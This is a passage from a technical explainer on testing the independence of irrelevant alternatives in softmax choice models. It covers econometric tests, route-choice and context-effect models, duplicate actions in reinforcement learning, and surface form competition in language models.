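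If the copy is exactly as attractive as the original, the analyst can compare A with both versions of B together. Under IIA, adding the copy lowers the log-odds of A by ln(2), while a perfect duplicate leaves them unchanged. This comparison uses every choice and needs only about 130 people per group. With two added copies it needs about 52, still more than the roughly 40 per group in the obstacle experiment.

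If the odds of A to B fall, people may be treating the copy as a decoy that makes B look better. A longer list might also change choices by itself, for example by pushing an option further down the screen. A third group that sees A, B and an unlike option C can reveal this. If each person chooses only once, the result describes only the group, as in the obstacle experiment. To learn about individuals, the analyst has to offer both lists to the same people several times.

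### Dropping an option from recorded choices

Hausman and McFadden proposed the best-known test of IIA for recorded choices in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (1981; journal version 1984). They assume that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as price and speed. If IIA holds, an analyst should get about the same weights with or without one of the options. The test has four steps.

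1. Fit softmax to everyone's choices. Call the estimated weights θ_all and their covariance matrix V_all.
2. Drop one option and everyone who chose it. Fit softmax to the remaining choices to get θ_sub and V_sub.
3. Keep only the weights that appear in both fits, and calculate
 T = (θ_sub − θ_all)′ · (V_sub − V_all)⁻¹ · (θ_sub − θ_all).
4. Reject IIA if T is too large for a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per shared weight.

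T measures how far the weights moved relative to how far chance alone would move them. Subtracting the covariance matrices is correct under IIA because the fit to all the data is then the most precise available, and its errors are uncorrelated with the difference between the fits.

Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 American households, each of which had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. They suspected that the two kinds of dryer were similar options, so they refitted the model without the households that had no dryer. The weight on running costs almost tripled, from −0.013 to −0.036, while the weight on the purchase price stayed at −0.016. The implied rate at which households discounted future running costs fell from about 120% a year to about 40%. T was 20.9 with six degrees of freedom, above the 1% threshold of 16.8, so they rejected softmax.

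Nested logit predicts that differences between similar options have more effect, which fits the larger weight on running costs. But similarity would tend to raise the weight on purchase price too, and that weight didn't change. Hausman and McFadden warn that the test can reject because IIA fails, because the analyst has chosen or measured the features badly, or both. Their own data had such problems. For instance, they used 1975 costs to explain the choice of dryers that households might have bought years earlier.

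They also tested IIA by fitting a nested logit, which becomes softmax when its similarity parameter k equals 1. With the two dryers in one nest, k was 0.364, more than five standard errors below 1. They then tried a nest that made little sense, grouping the gas dryer with no dryer and leaving the electric dryer on its own. Here k was 0.405, almost 24 standard errors below 1, so the test rejected softmax even more strongly with the wrong nest. An estimate of k below 1 is therefore good evidence against softmax but weak evidence that the options in the nest are the similar ones.

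### Elections with the same candidates everywhere

In the 1992 US presidential election, Ross Perot ran against Bill Clinton and George Bush. An analyst could fit softmax to all the votes, then refit it without Perot's voters and see whether the weights change. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics courses, objects that Perot was on the ballot in every state. People who voted for Clinton or Bush could have chosen him, so their votes aren't direct evidence of how people would have voted without him.

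Without information about voters or candidates, we cannot test IIA using the shares from a single choice set. Suppose commuters choose among a car and two identical buses, one red and one blue, and the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Softmax fits these shares exactly by giving the car a higher value. If we drop the blue bus and its passengers from the data, the odds of car to red bus are still 2:1 and softmax still fits, even though the buses are duplicates. Seshadri and Ugander give a general condition. If we draw a line from each option to each choice set that contains it, and the lines form no closed loop, then every possible pattern of choices satisfies IIA and there is nothing to test. A single choice set never forms a loop, but the copy test does because both of its choice sets contain A and B.

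The Hausman–McFadden test can work with a single list of options only because the options' features differ from person to person. Gas is cheaper for some households than for others, so researchers can estimate from their choices how much running costs affect which of the two dryers a household picks and how much they affect whether it has a dryer at all. The conclusion depends on describing those features correctly.

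Some elections do change the list of candidates. *Survey Statistics* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2026) gives the example of a two-round system, in which people first choose among all the candidates and then between two in a runoff. If Left gets 40% in the first round, Right 35% and the others 25%, IIA predicts that Left will win the runoff with 53%. A different result would count against IIA if the same people vote in both rounds and don't change their minds in between.

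### Splitting the sample

Another kind of test drops an option in the same way but compares how well the two sets of weights fit the remaining choices. *A Monte Carlo Study of Tests for the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives* (Fry and Harris, 1993) describes three versions. In one, McFadden, Kenneth Train and William Tye took twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. This test rarely rejects, because both sets of weights come partly from the same people and so agree more closely than the chi-square distribution allows for. In another, Joel Horowitz estimated the two sets of weights from separate random halves of the sample. The weights then differ too much, and the test rejects too often.

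In 1985, Kenneth Small and Cheng Hsiao combined the two methods so that the errors cancel.

1. Split the sample at random into two halves and fit softmax to each, giving weights θ₁ and θ₂.
2. Average them: θ_mix = w·θ₁ + (1 − w)·θ₂, with w = 1/√2, or about 0.71.
3. In the second half only, drop an option and everyone who chose it, and fit softmax again to get θ_sub.
4. Take twice the amount by which θ_sub has a higher log-likelihood than θ_mix on those remaining choices, and compare it with the same chi-square distribution as before.

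The weight of 0.71 comes from a short calculation. Let V be the variance of a fit to all the choices in one half, and V_sub the variance of the fit after dropping an option. Under IIA, the variance of θ_mix − θ_sub is

V_sub + (2w² − 1)·V.

The chi-square distribution is correct only if this equals V_sub, which requires w² = 1/2. The variance is too small at w = 0, where both sets of weights come from the same half, and too large at w = 1, where they come from different halves, as in Horowitz's test.

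The Small–Hsiao test splits the sample at random, so a different random seed can change its result. Daniel (2004) points this out in answer to a question on a mailing list for Stata users, and adds that it is no reason to look for a seed under which IIA holds.

### False alarms and missed violations

Fry and Harris tried these tests on simulated choices among three options, with expected shares of 45%, 40% and 15%. They first generated data that satisfied IIA and counted how often each test rejected it at the 5% level. They then gave the first two options normal random terms with a correlation of 0.5, adjusted each test's threshold so that its false-alarm rate was exactly 5%, and counted how often each test rejected IIA. The ranges in the table cover the results from dropping each of the three options in turn.

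| Test | False alarms, 250 people | False alarms, 1,000 people | Detections, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausman–McFadden | 3–10% | 8–9% | 0.4–13% |
| McFadden–Train–Tye | 0% | 0% | 18–71% |
| Horowitz | 26–30% | 26–27% | 4–6% |
| Small–Hsiao | 7–8% | 5–6% | 6–7% |

The Small–Hsiao test had about the right false-alarm rate with 1,000 people, but it was hardly more likely to reject IIA when IIA was false than when it was true. The Hausman–McFadden test did worst when the analyst dropped the dissimilar option and kept the two similar ones, which is the natural thing to try. The McFadden–Train–Tye test did best in that case, detecting the violation 71% of the time, but only with the adjusted threshold. With the standard threshold, it hardly ever rejects IIA, so it never raised a false alarm in the simulations.

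A correlation of 0.5 produces only a small violation, though. In the earlier calculation with a car and two buses, it raised the odds of choosing the car over the red bus only from 1 to 1.25. Even the planned copy test would need about 1,500 people per group to detect that change reliably. This partly explains the low detection rates, which don't show how well the tests would perform with near-perfect duplicates.

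Simulations in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model* (Cheng and Long, 2007) also give reason to distrust the three most discussed tests. According to Seshadri and Ugander, the tests often rejected data that satisfied IIA, even in extremely large samples, and often accepted data that didn't. Nicholas (2006) reports from an earlier version of the study that the false-alarm rate could be wrong with more than 1,000 people for Hausman–McFadden and sometimes with more than 500 for Small–Hsiao. Hausman and McFadden had calculated a false-alarm rate of almost exactly 5% with 1,000 people, but their example had a single feature that took the same values for everyone.

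The Hausman–McFadden statistic can also come out negative, which a chi-square variable can't. With one weight, the formula reduces to

T = (θ_sub − θ_all)² / (V_sub − V_all).

Suppose the two estimates differ by 0.3. If the variances are 0.040 and 0.030, T is 9 and the test rejects IIA. If they are 0.030 and 0.031, T is −90. Hausman and McFadden took negative values as support for IIA, because T was always small and positive when they recalculated it with a different variance estimate.

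In *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test* (2011), Wim Vijverberg found 276 published studies that had used the test, and 16% of the values they reported were negative. Most of those studies had accepted IIA. He argues that this is a mistake, because a large difference between the weights can produce a large negative value as easily as a large positive one. He traces the negative values to V_sub. The usual formula treats the people who remain after an option is dropped as a fixed group, even though a new set of random terms would have put different people in it. His version uses each person's predicted probability of being in the group, which keeps V_sub − V_all positive.

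With this correction, the statistic stayed close to a chi-square distribution in small samples, whereas the usual version was still far from it with 100,000 people. Vijverberg also simulated data that violated IIA. Among samples of 1,000 in which the corrected test rejected IIA, the usual test rejected it in only about 11%, even after he adjusted its threshold. The corrected test still has little power for some kinds of data.

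An analyst who has to use one of these tests can set the threshold by simulation, much as Fry and Harris did. She fits softmax to her data, generates a thousand artificial data sets from the fitted model and calculates the test statistic for each. If the statistic from her real data is larger than 95% of the artificial ones, she rejects IIA. This corrects the false-alarm rate for her data but doesn't give a weak test more power.

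Newer tests can detect other faults. *Specification test on mixed logit models* (Hahn, Hausman and Lustig, 2020) extends the Hausman–McFadden test to mixed logit, one of the usual replacements for softmax. *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models* calculates the precision of the estimates in two ways and compares the results, which should agree if the model is right. The comparison is sensitive to unrecorded differences in taste, which can make a population violate IIA.

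### How much data a general test needs

All these tests look for particular kinds of violation. Seshadri and Ugander asked how many choices an analyst would need to detect any violation at all, using the best possible test. Let δ be the distance between the real choice probabilities and the nearest ones that satisfy IIA, and let d be the sum of the sizes of all the choice sets under study. They prove that the number of choices needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to √d/δ², apart from factors that depend on how the choice sets overlap. For n options, the bound is proportional to:

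| Choice sets | Lower bound on the number of choices |
|---|---|
| Every possible subset | √n · 2^(n/2) / ((ln n)^(5/2) · δ²) |
| Every pair | n / δ² |

The bound for testing every subset grows exponentially with n, doubling with every two extra options if slower-growing terms are ignored. It grows this fast because a violation could involve any combination of the choice sets. Ten options have 1,013 subsets with at least two members, and twenty have more than a million. If people violated IIA only in one set of seventeen options, an analyst who had never offered that set could not detect the violation.

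The copy test compares only two choice sets, one with a particular copy and one without it, to check whether the copy changes the odds of A to B. For a perfect duplicate, about 160 people per group are enough, however many options the full list has. A negative result gives no information about any other pair of options. An analyst who suspects several groups of duplicates has to test each one, with stricter thresholds to limit the total number of false alarms, but the work grows with the number of groups rather than the number of subsets.

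The theorem covers the worst case and gives only a rate of growth, so it can't be used to calculate how many choices a given study needs. It also doesn't apply when the analyst has good reason to expect a certain kind of violation. Similar options usually take probability from one another in a predictable direction, and a test for that effect alone has far fewer patterns to rule out.

### Paired comparisons and the product rule

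If people have only ever chosen between two options at a time, the copy test is impossible, but the analyst can still check whether the odds multiply:

odds(a:b) × odds(b:c) = odds(a:c).

This is the product rule, which the Bradley–Terry model implies. To test it, the analyst calculates

G = ln odds(a:b) + ln odds(b:c) − ln odds(a:c),

which should be 0. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of 1/count over the six counts involved. Suppose each pair gets 200 choices. People prefer a to b by 120 to 80 and b to c by 120 to 80, but split evenly between a and c. The rule predicts odds of 2.25 to 1 for a over c, so G is ln(2.25), or 0.81. The standard error is 0.25, and the result is more than three standard errors from 0. If each pair splits about evenly, detecting a factor of 2 with 80% power takes about 200 choices per pair.

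A joint test is needed when there are many options. Twenty options make 190 pairs, and Bradley–Terry fits them with 19 differences in value, which leaves 171 independent constraints to test. Testing each separately at the 5% level would give eight or nine false positives on average if the model were correct. A single likelihood-ratio test avoids this by comparing Bradley–Terry with a model that gives every pair its own probability, provided there are enough choices per pair.

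Even a clear failure of the product rule doesn't show that similarity caused it. Suppose half of a group follows Bradley–Terry with odds of 9 to 1 for a over b and 9 to 1 for b over c, and therefore 81 to 1 for a over c. The other half picks at random. The whole group then chooses a over b 70% of the time and b over c 70% of the time. The product rule predicts odds of 5.4 to 1 for a over c, but the actual odds are 2.9 to 1. The group violates the rule even though every person in it obeys it and no two options are more alike than any others.

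Careless answers have the same effect. If everyone has the strong preferences but 10% of answers are random clicks, the odds are 6.1 to 1 for each of the first two pairs and 15 to 1 for the third, instead of the 38 to 1 that the rule predicts. People may also weigh features differently from one pair to the next, as they seem to have done with the three gambles.

To connect a failure with similarity, the analyst needs a separate measure of how alike the options are, such as ratings from other people. She can then check whether choices between similar options are more decisive than the product rule predicts, and whether the rule holds better when all the options are equally dissimilar. Passing the test doesn't show that softmax is correct either, as the example of the car and two buses showed.

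### Routes that share a road

Drivers choosing a route across a city face a long list of near-duplicates, since many routes differ by only a street or two. Unlike the similarity of two records or two paraphrases, the overlap between routes is easy to measure on a map. Path-size logit, a common correction in travel research, gives each route r a size between 0 and 1 and multiplies its softmax weight by a power of that size:

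P(r | S) ∝ PS(r)^γ · exp(β·v(r))

PS(r) = sum over r's road sections s of [length(s)/length(r)] · [1/(number of routes in S that use s)].

A route that shares no road has size 1, and each of n identical routes has size 1/n. Suppose three equally good routes are each 10 km long, and two of them share 8 km. The size of each overlapping route is 0.8 · 1/2 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.6. With γ = 1, the probability of choosing the third route is 1/(1 + 0.6 + 0.6), or 45%, compared with 33% under softmax.

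At γ = 0 the formula is softmax, so an analyst can test IIA by estimating γ from recorded trips and checking whether it differs from 0. As with k in nested logit, the estimate also reflects factors other than similarity. For example, if the shared 8 km is a pleasant riverside road and the records don't describe the scenery, drivers will choose the overlapping routes more often and the estimate of γ will be too low, even if they treat the two routes as near-duplicates.

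Another difficulty is that the analyst has to generate the list of routes, because a satellite navigation record shows which route a driver took but not which others she considered. Suppose the program adds a 40 km detour that uses the same 8 km of road. Almost nobody would take it, but it lowers the size of each overlapping route from 0.6 to 0.47. This raises the separate route's share from 45% to about 52%, more than it would get if the other two were exact duplicates. Analysts can avoid this by removing absurd routes from the list or giving them less weight in the size calculation.

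### Clicks and context

Websites record many choices from lists that keep changing, so they can supply comparisons like those in the copy test. *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives* (Benson, Kumar and Tomkins, 2016) presents several tests based on the principle that, under IIA, certain quantities should have the same distribution whatever else is on the list. The data included clicks on types of Japanese restaurant in search results and the genres that people played on the music service last.fm. In *When Big Data Meets Discrete Choice*, a set of slides that covers this work, Tomkins says that IIA sometimes holds and sometimes does not.

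Changes in the odds can also help an analyst find nests. In a nested logit with one level of nests, adding an option changes the odds between two others only if the new option shares a nest with exactly one of them. *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives* presents the first algorithm for finding nests automatically. Nested logit with the nests the algorithm found predicted choices better than softmax.

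A website doesn't choose its lists at random, however, and this can hide a violation of IIA as well as create one. Suppose commuters in one district split evenly between the car and a red bus. In another district they prefer the bus by 2 to 1, so the company adds an identical blue bus there. The bus passengers split evenly between the two colours, so each of the three options gets a third. The odds of car to red bus are then 1:1 in both districts, and IIA seems to hold even though the buses are duplicates. Search engines create the same problem when they show more sushi restaurants to people who like sushi.

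Several models let the value of an option depend on the rest of the list, which makes it possible to test softmax against a specific alternative. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) introduces the context-dependent model, in which each option b on the list raises or lowers the value of each other option a by an amount u(a, b):

P(a | S) ∝ exp(v(a) + sum of u(a, b) over every other b in S).

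If every u is 0, this model is softmax, so a likelihood-ratio test can compare the two. This test performed well in simulations, while a test against a completely general model rejected IIA far too often when IIA was true. The first test requires an alternative model that suits the data, and *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) points out that none yet exists for people's choices of which items are most alike.

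Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, work with features instead of individual options, so their model can make predictions about options that nobody has seen before. The weights θ on the features x(a) change with the average features x̄(S) of the list:

P(a | S) ∝ exp((θ + M·x̄(S)) · x(a)).

The matrix M records how much the average of one feature changes the weight on another. A negative number on its diagonal means a feature becomes less attractive when more of the list has it, which is consistent with the similarity effect, and a positive number is consistent with the attraction effect. In Tomlinson and Benson's data, people who saw more oily kinds of sushi were more averse to oiliness, and people who saw more hotels on sale were willing to pay more. They present these as correlations and suggest following them up with experiments.

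Both models can fit the two buses exactly, but they don't treat further copies correctly. Suppose each model gives the car half of the trips with one bus and half with two. The pairwise model does this by setting u to −ln(2) between the buses, and the feature model by using a single feature, being a bus, with θ = 2.08 and M = −4.16. With more identical buses, the car's share should stay at one half, but the models predict:

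| Identical buses | Softmax | Pairwise effects | Average features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 57% | 49% |
| 10 | 9% | 98% | 35% |

In the pairwise model, every bus halves the weight of every other bus, so if there are ten buses, they are almost never chosen. In the feature model, the average can't rise above 1 however many buses there are, so the correction stops growing. An analyst whose data covers only lists with one or two buses can't tell these models apart, and would need to offer longer lists to find out which forecast to trust.

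## Agents with redundant actions

If an artificial agent chooses by softmax, its choices satisfy IIA whatever its actions are, so its designer doesn't need a statistical test to check. The designer does need to know how much duplicate actions change where the agent goes and what it learns. Researchers can study this directly by copying an action in a simulated world and retraining the agent.

### A small bonus at every step

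*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) starts with an agent that has three actions, two of which lead to the same state. If the agent maximises the entropy of its actions and there are no rewards, it takes each action a third of the time, so it enters the shared state two-thirds of the time. This is the same bias as in the game with two jump buttons. But if the agent plans ahead, duplicate actions in later states also affect its choice.

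An entropy-regularised agent calculates the value of an action, Q, from the value of the states it leads to, V:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (average of V(s′) over the next states s′).

Here r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor, which is usually below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. V is the value of the menu of actions in a state, including the entropy bonus, as in Pitis's theorem. If a state has n equivalent actions instead of one, its value rises by ln(n)/β. This also raises the value of every action that leads to that state, so the bonuses add up along a path.

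Suppose an agent stands at a fork between two corridors, each ten steps long and ending in the same reward. At each step, one button moves the agent forward in the left corridor, and either of two buttons does in the right corridor. With no discounting, the right corridor is worth 10·ln(2)/β more, so the agent chooses it with odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, at every β. The agent prefers the left corridor only if its reward is larger by more than 10·ln(2)/β, which is 6.9 at β = 1 and 0.69 at β = 10.

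Duplicates can also stop an agent from finishing a task. Suppose the agent can leave a room for a reward of 10, which ends the task, or press a button that does nothing. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and one idle button, it leaves with probability 65% at each step. With ten idle buttons, staying forever has a soft value of ln(10)/(1 − γ), or about 23, and the probability of leaving falls to about two in a million. If β is raised to 10 with the same ten buttons, the soft value of staying forever is only 2.3, and the agent leaves almost at once.

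Pitis shows that a softmax agent loses at most ln(N)/(β·(1 − γ)) in reward compared with the best policy, where N is the number of actions. Copies of an action count towards N, so they raise this limit. In the room with ten idle buttons and an exit, the limit is 24 at β = 1, which is more than the whole reward. Pitis also proves that the agent's actual reward never falls as β rises, provided it has the right values. An agent that is still learning doesn't have the right values yet, and a high β gives it less chance to correct its mistakes.

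Soft values can even become infinite if some actions make the future count for more, as an investment might. In an example from Pitis, a safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, while a risky one has a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 20. But softmax sometimes chooses the risky one, and the equations for the soft values have no finite solution when β is below 0.38. Repeating his calculation with n copies of the risky action gives a threshold of ln(27n/4)/5, which is 0.84 for ten copies. He shows that the threshold disappears if the distant future eventually stops mattering under every policy.

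### Entropy over next states

Baram and colleagues propose rewarding an agent for the variety of states it reaches instead of the variety of actions it takes. Without any rewards, an agent would ideally visit all states equally often, but the entropy of its visits is difficult to estimate. They substitute the entropy of the next state, which covers only one step ahead, and call it transition entropy.

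Ordinary entropy regularisation gives action a a bonus of −ln π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes it in state s. For transition entropy the bonus is

g(s, a) = −(average of ln P(s′|s, π) over the states s′ that a leads to),

where P(s′|s, π) is the agent's overall chance of moving from s to s′. This bonus splits into two parts:

g(s, a) = H(s′|s, a) + KL(P(·|s, a) ‖ P(·|s, π)).

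The first part, the model entropy, measures how unpredictable the action's own result is. The second, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the probability distribution of the action's results differs from that of the agent's behaviour as a whole. Baram and colleagues call it the action redundancy term, although a high value means that the action is not redundant. They drop the first part when they build agents because it rewards noise that the agent can't control, so an agent might keep choosing actions with random results, such as rolling dice.

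In a deterministic task, where each action has one certain result, the model entropy is 0 and the bonus becomes

g(s, a) = −ln(π(a|s) + η(s, a)).

The redundancy score η(s, a) is the total probability of all the other actions that lead to the same next state. The formula therefore treats equivalent actions as one. In the example with three actions, it favours entering the shared state half the time:

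| Probabilities of the three actions | Chance of the shared state | Action entropy | Transition entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.10 | 0.64 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Transition entropy also removes the bias in the earlier examples. The second button in the right corridor no longer affects the odds at the fork, which return to 1 to 1, and ten idle buttons have the same effect as one. If two buttons lead to the same state but differ in power use, the agent always presses the one that uses less power and applies softmax only between different next states. This is nested logit with k near 0, where the actions that lead to the same state form a nest.

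To calculate η, the agent has to know which actions lead to the same state. Learning to predict the next state can be hard, for instance when the state is a screen full of pixels, so Baram and colleagues instead train a network to predict the action from the states before and after it. If the agent takes all three actions equally often and the next state is the shared one, the network should give the actions probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Any action with a probability above 0 could have led there, so the first two are equivalent. The method only works if the agent sometimes tries every action.

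When results are partly random, the redundancy ratio replaces the score:

ζ(s, a, s′) = ln[q(a|s, s′) / π(a|s)],

where q is the network's prediction. Its average over the states that the action leads to equals the KL divergence. For the two equivalent actions in the example, ζ is ln(1/2 ÷ 1/3), or 0.41, the same as the −ln(2/3) that the score gives. For the third it is ln(3), or 1.10.

The ratio also applies when the results of different actions only partly overlap. Suppose the second action leads to the third action's state 10% of the time. If the agent chooses each action with equal probability, the average bonuses for the three actions are 0.46, 0.19 and 1.00. The second action gets the smallest bonus because its results are closest to the agent's average results.

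This approach moves the problem of recognising duplicates from actions to states. If the state records the colour of the bus a traveller boarded, the red bus and the blue bus lead to different next states, so transition entropy counts them separately, just as softmax does. The designer still has to decide that colour doesn't matter and leave it out of the state.

### Four rooms, video games and simulated robots

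Baram and colleagues tested two algorithms. MinRed SAC adds the redundancy bonus to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used form of entropy-regularised learning. MinRed Q-learning chooses actions in the usual way, but after every step it records the same result for all the actions that the backward network classifies as equivalent, so the agent doesn't have to try each one separately.

The first test used a simulated floor with four rooms. The agent started in the bottom right corner and had 100 steps to find a goal in the top left, which was the only source of reward. It could move up, down, left or right, but its list of actions included many copies of "right". With 35 copies, an agent that picks evenly from the list goes right 92% of the time and goes left only two or three times in 100 steps. It almost never reaches the goal, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. As the number of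 copies grew, ordinary SAC stayed near the start and failed, while MinRed SAC still reached the goal.

The second test used Atari games. To create redundancy, the experimenters let the agent choose two moves at a time, which increased the number of actions from 4 to 16 in Breakout and from 6 to 36 in three other games. Many pairs have the same effect. On an open floor with four directions, for example, the 16 pairs lead to only nine places, and four of the pairs return to the start. Seaquest already had 18 actions, so they left its list unchanged. In several games, ordinary Q-learning gained nothing from the longer list, but MinRed Q-learning did better, sometimes by a wide margin. Baram and colleagues show these results only as learning curves.

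The Atari agents explored by ε-greedy, not softmax, so these results are evidence that duplicate actions slow learning in general. Replacing softmax with ε-greedy doesn't solve the problem, because ε-greedy picks its random actions from the same list, duplicates included.

In the third test, SAC controlled five simulated robot bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. MinRed SAC and ordinary SAC performed similarly when the robot was rewarded continually for its progress, but MinRed SAC did clearly better when the robot earned nothing until it had covered a set distance. This suggests that redundancy mainly harms exploration, since a robot that receives constant feedback has less need to explore. The experimenters set the weight of the redundancy bonus separately for each task, from a hundredth of the ordinary entropy weight up to the full weight, so the gains may partly depend on tuning.

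Robots like these choose forces from a continuous range, where exact copies are rare, but a whole range of settings can have the same effect. Suppose a throttle goes from 0 to 10, but the engine reaches full speed at 4. If all speeds are equally good, softmax over throttle settings chooses full speed 60% of the time. Relabelling the dial so that the engine reaches full speed only at 10 would remove this bias without changing what the engine can do. Pitis notes that softmax over continuous actions always requires a choice of how to label the actions, and that SAC gives equal weight to equal lengths in whatever units the designer chose.

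### Masking redundant actions

Designers can also remove duplicates before the agent chooses. A mask sets the probability of some actions to 0 in a particular state, and softmax then applies to the rest. Programmers often write masks by hand for complex games. *No Prior Mask* (Zhong, Yang and Zhao, 2023) cites a case in which a mask cut the training time for the game Honor of Kings from 80 hours to 65.

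Writing a mask by hand is difficult because actions can be duplicates in one state and not in another. MiniGrid, a set of simple maze tasks, has seven actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop, toggle and done. If the agent is carrying nothing and faces an empty square, the last four do nothing, so an agent that chooses uniformly at random among the seven wastes 57% of its steps in such states. When the agent faces a key, picking up is no longer a duplicate of the other three.

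Zhong and colleagues learn the mask from experience. They compare two actions a and b in state s by

M(s, a, b) = KL(P(·|s, a) ‖ P(·|s, b)),

which is 0 if both lead to the same states with the same probabilities. They sort the actions into groups in which every M is below a threshold ε, keep one arbitrary member of each group and mask the others. Like Baram and colleagues, they estimate the comparison with a network that predicts actions from pairs of states. Training the mask requires no rewards, so a designer can reuse it when the agent gets a new task in the same environment.

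They prove that replacing one group by a single member costs the agent at most

γ · r_max · √(2ε) / (1 − γ)²,

where r_max is the largest reward for one step. This guarantee is weak for near-duplicates. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, no policy can earn more than 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, ε would have to be below about 0.000000005, which is far more precise than a network trained on samples could measure. The real loss may be much smaller than the limit. The proof also assumes that rewards depend only on the state, so the method would merge two buttons that lead to the same state even if one of them used more power.

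In *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) add a second step after grouping the actions. They keep the actions whose results differ most from the agent's average results, using the same KL divergence as Baram and colleagues. They tested this on mazes with 64 and 128 actions, eight MiniGrid tasks and three Atari games, with five training runs each. Their agent generally learned faster than agents using No Prior Mask or PPO, a standard algorithm, without a mask. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a box in the next room. Their agent reached the second room by 100,000 steps, while the others were still exploring the first room at 200,000.

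When they removed the grouping step and masked only actions with little effect, the agent did poorly on two of the MiniGrid tasks, where the methods with grouping did better. They also changed No Prior Mask to keep a random action from each group instead of the first one listed, and its results improved. If the actions in each group had been exact duplicates, it wouldn't have mattered which one the agent kept, so some groups probably contained actions that were not interchangeable.

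Liu and colleagues' rule for keeping actions also has a flaw as printed. It divides each action's effect by the total for its group and keeps the action if the result is above a threshold, for which 0.8 worked best. In a group of two exact duplicates, each would score 0.5, so the rule would remove both. The program they ran presumably keeps at least one.

Research on language-model agents sometimes uses the word "redundant" in a different sense. *LAMB* (2026) defines a redundant action as one that reveals nothing new, changes nothing relevant to the task and isn't needed for a later step. By this definition, repeating a "pick" command may be useful, because the task may involve two objects, while a detour of varied commands can be redundant. An agent could avoid these redundant steps and still give too much probability to duplicate actions.

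### How to check an agent

Pitis suggests testing for IIA by adding or removing other actions and checking whether ln(π(a)/π(b)) changes for a fixed pair of actions a and b. The test can detect IIA violations in rules such as ε-greedy and Thompson sampling. But a softmax agent with fixed values passes by construction, even if ten of its eleven actions are copies, so passing doesn't show that the agent handles duplicates well.

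A designer who is worried about duplicates should instead check whether the total probability of a group grows when someone adds a copy to it. The two tests give opposite verdicts on the car and the buses:

| Rule | ln odds of car to red bus, with one bus and with two | Total probability of the buses, with one and with two |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0, then 0 | 50%, then 67% |
| Nested logit, k = 0.5 | 0, then 0.35 | 50%, then 59% |
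| Copies share one option's probability | 0, then 0.69 | 50%, then 50% |

The check has four steps.

1. Choose an action and record its probability p.
2. Add an exact copy of it, and let the agent recalculate its values or train again.
3. Add up the probabilities of the original and the copy. If the total is still p, the agent has ignored the duplicate. Under softmax with unchanged values it rises to 2p/(1 + p), for example from 10% to 18%.
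4. Replace the copy with a genuinely different action of equal value, and confirm that the probability of the original falls.

The last step matters because an agent that ignored every new action would pass the first three. An agent that always takes the best action also passes those three if no actions tie for best, but it fails if there are ties and it breaks them by giving each tied action on the list an equal chance.

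Engineers can easily run either test in an uninformative way. Many agents use a network that scores every action and then applies softmax to the scores. Hiding an action after the network has calculated the scores can't change the log-odds between the remaining actions, whatever the network has learned. Pitis's test is informative only if the engineer gives the network a different list of actions or trains it on one.

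Looking at a single state can also mislead when the agent plans ahead. Suppose both corridors have one button at each step, and the engineer adds a second button at the last step of the right corridor. Without discounting, the odds at the fork change from 1:1 to 2:1 in favour of the right, although the fork still has the same two actions. The extra button has changed the values, but Pitis's test at the fork would seem to show a violation of IIA. Comparing how often the agent reaches the end of each corridor, with and without the extra button, reveals the cause.

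### Wordings that compete

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, applying softmax to its scores for the possible next tokens. Its complete actions are strings of text, and most meanings can be expressed by many different strings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe a problem this creates for multiple-choice questions. In one question, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options for what he should use are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model that understands the question may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so a wrong answer with more common wording can get a higher probability.

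An answer with many wordings is at a disadvantage here because the test compares single strings. The same is true when a system outputs its single most probable wording. In an example from Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-3, an early large language model, has to choose the most populous nation in North America. It ranks "USA" above "Canada", but "Canada" above "U.S. of A.".

Sampling can favour meanings with one wording or meanings with several, depending on the temperature, a setting that acts like 1/β. Suppose a model gives 50% to a meaning with one wording and 10% to each of five wordings of another, and all six wordings start with different words. At temperature 1, each meaning appears half the time. The meaning with one wording appears 83% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 31% of the time at temperature 2.

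The bias from the two corridors can also appear in text. If an answer has ten places where either of two synonyms fits, it can be worded in 1,024 ways. If developers trained a model with a plain entropy bonus over tokens, and all wordings were equally good, this answer would become 1,024 times as likely as one with a single wording. The reference policy in RLHF prevents this.

To correct for competition in multiple-choice tests, Holtzman and colleagues divide each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". Suppose the probability of "whirlpool bath" is one in a million after the neutral phrase and one in 10,000 after the question, while that of "puddle" is one in 10,000 after the phrase and one in 1,000 after the question. "Puddle" is still the more probable answer after the question, but the corrected method picks "whirlpool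 bath" because its probability rose by a factor of 100, compared with 10 for "puddle".

They tried this on 16 sets of questions with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Depending on the size, the correction gave the best or equal best score on between 62.5% and 87% of the sets. With the largest GPT-3 model, the results included large gains and some losses:

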